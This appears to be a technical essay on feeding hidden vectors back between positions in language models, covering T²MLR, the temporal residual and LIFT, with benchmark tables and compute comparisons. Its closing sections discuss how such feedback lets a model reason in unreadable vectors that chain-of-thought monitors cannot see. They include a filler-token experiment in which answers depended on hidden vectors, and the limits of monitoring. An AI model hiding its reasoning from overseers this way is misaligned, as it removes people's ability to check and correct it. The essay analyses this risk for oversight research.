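The last layer's output may not be the best vector to pass to the next position. *T²MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the output of a later middle layer at one position into an earlier layer at the next, and found that a loop over only 20% of the layers often worked better than a loop over all of them. Xiong and colleagues tested each block of two small models as the source, and the best was the seventh of eight in one and the eighth of ten in the other. A plausible reason is that the last layer specializes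 in predicting the next word, which the next position receives anyway.

The paper's own design, Attention Latent Feedback, lets each attention or feed-forward step read the outputs of the same step and all later ones at the previous position, and learn how to weight them. This lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.024. Adding it to models that already had Attention Residuals lowered the loss by almost as much, 0.022 to 0.023. Access to lower layers at the same position, which Attention Residuals provide, therefore does not replace access to higher layers at the previous position.

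T²MLR also shows what the feedback adds to ordinary attention. In one task, the text first lists a random string for each of the 120 possible shuffles of five objects. The model then has to follow a series of shuffles and look up the right string after each one. A four-layer T²MLR model was almost perfect on series of up to 32 shuffles, the longest in its training data. A transformer and a recurrent network of the same size failed to learn the task, even with more than twice as many training steps. The task requires both a running state, which is hard for the transformer, and a large lookup table, which is hard for the recurrent network.

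### Adding feedback to a finished model

Developers may not have to train a new model from scratch. *Write Back the Δ (2026)* describes Recirculation, which writes a deep layer's vector into a shallower layer of a model with frozen weights, much like back-patching. A trained version works considerably better than earlier designs did when researchers added them late. Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, give each position a second residual stream B next to the usual stream A. Every attention or feed-forward step f reads a mixture of the two and writes to both:

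u = r_A · A + r_B · B

A ← A + f(u)

B ← B + s_B · f(u)

B starts from its own rescaled final value at the previous position. Because r_B starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly as before, then gradually learns to use the second stream. The change adds 2,752 parameters to a Qwen3.5 model that has 4.2 billion.

After 5 billion tokens of training, the feedback model's accuracy on two sets of problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, was 7 and 13 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary model trained on the same data. Its solutions were 9% shorter. Each training token required about 2.9 times as much computation, but with a quarter of the fine-tuning tokens, the feedback model still led by 3.6 points on competition problems, even though the ordinary model had used 1.4 times as much computation. On a broader set of benchmarks, the two models performed equally well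 when trained with equal computation.

The same experiments show that the parallel approximation can be misleading. Of eight training methods, the one with only two passes had the lowest loss when the researchers also measured it with two passes. But when that model generated text with exact feedback, it was no more accurate than the ordinary model. Reinforcement learning was more fragile still, and a small mismatch between training and use did a lot of damage, as rounding errors can. A version that scored the model's answers with three parallel passes improved for 100 steps, then fell from 76% to 13% accuracy in the next 50. Training remained stable when the software stored the vectors from generation and reused them.

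### LIFT and its teacher

Tirosh, Amos and Geva's Latent Information Feedback Transformer (LIFT) removes the waiting in another way. For most of training, it receives states that a different model has computed in advance.

A state here is a distribution over possible next tokens. LIFT keeps the 1,024 highest logits and turns them into probabilities:

s(i+1) = softmax(the 1,024 highest logits at position i / 1.5)

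Dividing by 1.5 flattens the distribution, which gives the less likely tokens more weight. The model averages the embeddings of these tokens, weighted by s. A small network then merges the average with the embedding of the token actually in the text. After "Fido is a", position 3 receives "dog" along with the information that, say, "puppy" and "good" were also likely. The merging network accounts for 3% of the parameters in the largest model.

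The teacher is an ordinary pretrained transformer with the same vocabulary as the student. It reads each training text in one parallel pass and produces a distribution at every position, which becomes the student's input state there. The student learns to predict both the next token and the teacher's next distribution. All its inputs exist before it starts, so its training takes L steps, as usual. Tirosh and colleagues chose distributions because each entry refers to the same token in both models, whereas the models' internal vectors have no common coordinates.

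In the last 10% of training, the student runs once or twice to produce its own states, then trains on those and no longer needs the teacher. Training also leaves out the states for part of the data, so the finished model can process a prompt in a single parallel pass and use feedback only while generating text.

The shuffles of five objects show what the extra path can do. All the models had two layers, and their training series had up to 16 shuffles:

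| Model | How it was trained | Series it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 8 times the usual training | in parallel | up to 6 shuffles, chance from 12 |
| LIFT without a teacher | one position at a time | up to 16 |
| LIFT taught by the model above | in parallel | up to 16, then 96% at 32 and 65% at 64 |
| LIFT taught by the transformer | in parallel | up to 12, about half at 16 |

The last row is surprising because the student solved every series of 12 shuffles, while its teacher got only 3% right. This is likely because the teacher gets the first few shuffles in each series right, which gives the student enough good examples to learn a single update and apply it to later shuffles. But this student failed on series longer than those in training, so it hadn't learned to keep a state indefinitely.

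For language, Tirosh and colleagues trained models of three sizes, the largest on 107 billion tokens. This table gives their perplexity:

| Parameters | LIFT | Transformer, same tokens | Transformer, same computation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 30.65 | 32.43 | 31.04 | 31.77 |
| 350 million | 23.82 | 25.15 | 24.32 | 24.52 |
| 1 billion | 18.81 | 19.79 | 19.17 | 19.40 |

"Distillation" is a transformer that learns to match the teacher's distributions but gets no states as input. It does worse than LIFT, so receiving the states itself helps. When the researchers switched off the states in the trained 1-billion-parameter model, its perplexity rose to 19.62, close to that of an ordinary transformer.

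With the same number of tokens, LIFT also did better in 33 of 36 comparisons on downstream benchmarks. It was especially good at continuing patterns and adding up several numbers, though at 1 billion parameters the distilled model was slightly better at addition. The two larger sizes had only one training run each.

The equal-computation column includes the computation for running the teacher but evidently not for training it. Each teacher was the same size as its student and was trained on twice as many tokens, while the matched transformer was trained on only about 42% more tokens than LIFT. This is reasonable if a suitable teacher already exists, but a developer who had to train one first would do better to use that computation on the model itself.

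### Is feedback worth the computation?

Tirosh and colleagues also compared LIFT with repeated-pass designs, using models with 135 million parameters and a fixed compute budget, so methods that used less compute per token could process more tokens. Lower is better for perplexity and for the arithmetic score, which is measured in bits per byte.

| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Arithmetic | Multiple choice |
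|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23.0 billion | 18.02 | 2.30 | 38.1% |
| LIFT | 16.2 billion | 18.04 | 2.18 | 38.0% |
| Full-bandwidth design | 17.8 billion | 18.58 | 2.25 | 37.6% |
| T²MLR | 10.0 billion | 19.92 | 2.27 | 36.5% |

The repeated-pass models did worse than the plain transformer on everything except arithmetic. LIFT matched the plain transformer on perplexity and multiple choice, and did better on arithmetic and on tasks that require a written answer. T²MLR fell furthest behind because it makes 16 passes through its middle layers. The researchers wrote their own version of the full-bandwidth model because the original code wasn't available yet.

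Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, reach a more favorable conclusion. They trained models with 60 to 778 million parameters, used two passes for most updates, and tuned the settings separately for each design. The results depended most on the amount of distinct text per parameter. With a compute budget that let the plain transformer train on its data twice, the feedback models needed 8% more computation to reach the same loss at 12.5 tokens per parameter, but 15 to 18% less at 100 and 44 to 48% less at 400. The two designs needed equal computation at about 33 tokens per parameter.

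The two studies are hard to reconcile. Tirosh and colleagues compared models with about 74 distinct training tokens per parameter, and trained the plain transformer on them for a little over two epochs. Huang and colleagues' estimate implies that feedback should have outperformed the plain transformer under those conditions. The difference may come from tuning or from how each design combines the vector with the token. It suggests that neither result settles whether repeated passes help in general.

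Huang and colleagues note that their comparison holds model size fixed. Feedback makes a model perform as if it had 10 to 19% more parameters, but it increases training computation by 20 to 27%. In every case they fitted, a larger plain transformer trained with the same computation reached a slightly lower loss. However, the larger model needs more computation for each token it generates, while feedback adds almost none at that stage. Feedback is therefore most attractive to developers who expect to generate a lot of text or who can't fit a larger model into memory.

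### The case for keeping the rules

The main objection is that feeding vectors back makes oversight harder. A model that can pass intermediate results on as vectors doesn't need to write as much of its reasoning as text, and people can read only the text. Feeding vectors back also multiplies the opaque serial depth by the number of steps.

The temporal residual provides the clearest evidence that this can happen. Its developers fine-tuned the model on reasoning texts in which filler tokens replaced part of the reasoning. Without writing any reasoning, the model then solved 21% of GSM8K problems when it answered immediately and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. An ordinary model with the same training gained nothing from the filler. The feedback model's gain disappeared when the developers set the carried vector to zero, so the reasoning must have depended on that vector. They had trained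 the model to work this way, but feedback shortened its written solutions even without that training. Wang and colleagues also saw shorter reasoning in their base models, though the effect was smaller after instruction tuning.

The issue became public in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved Astra's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). In a co-written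 2025 paper, the chief scientist had also asked developers to report on exactly this (Constantin 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

Raschka considers the alarm over looping exaggerated, because reusing layers adds computation before each token, as a larger model does, without suppressing the chain of thought. A larger model may also need to write less. This is a good argument when the number of loops is small and fixed, since the depth between tokens then grows only by a small, fixed factor. It doesn't apply to feedback between positions, where the chain of unreadable computation gets longer with every token the model writes.

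Developers might avoid the problem by passing on only states that people can read. DiffusionGemma worked just as well when each position could pass on only its eight most probable tokens. LIFT's states are also distributions over tokens, so researchers could test the same restriction on it. Early evidence is less encouraging, because Tirosh and colleagues found that training with a narrower channel lost a significant part of the gain. LIFT may therefore rely on information spread over many unlikely tokens, which would be hard for people to interpret.

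Interpretability research could help with vectors that can't be read directly in this way. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence (2026)* finds that a latent reasoning step does problem-specific computation that affects the answer, and locates most of it in a single transition between vectors. This shows where the computation happens, but not what it is about. *Latent Chain-of-Thought? (2025)* looks for intermediate answers inside Huginn and finds little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but what can be decoded depends strongly on the method and the layer. A monitor therefore can't conclude from a negative result of this kind that nothing is hidden.

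### What a test at frontier scale would need to show

These experiments used models of at most a few billion parameters, and most of them measured loss or short answers. Frontier models go through long reinforcement learning and write thousands of tokens of reasoning, which could make feedback either more valuable or redundant. The temporal residual's lead on competition problems shrank from 7.5 to 4.2 points after 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

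A fair test would give a feedback model and a plain transformer the same total budget for training and use, and let the plain model be larger. Researchers would give both the same reinforcement learning and score them on text they generate token by token, since scores from parallel passes can misrepresent how well a model generates text this way. If the feedback model didn't perform better under these conditions, there would be little reason to accept any loss of oversight.

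If the model with feedback did win, the next step would be to measure how much of its reasoning still appears in the text. Researchers could give both models tasks with a hidden objective and compare how often a monitor that reads only the chain of thought detects it. They could also restrict the feedback to content that people can interpret, retrain the model, and measure how much of the lead remains. If most of it remained, developers could relax the rules and still read the reasoning, but if it disappeared, the lead would have come from reasoning that people can't check.
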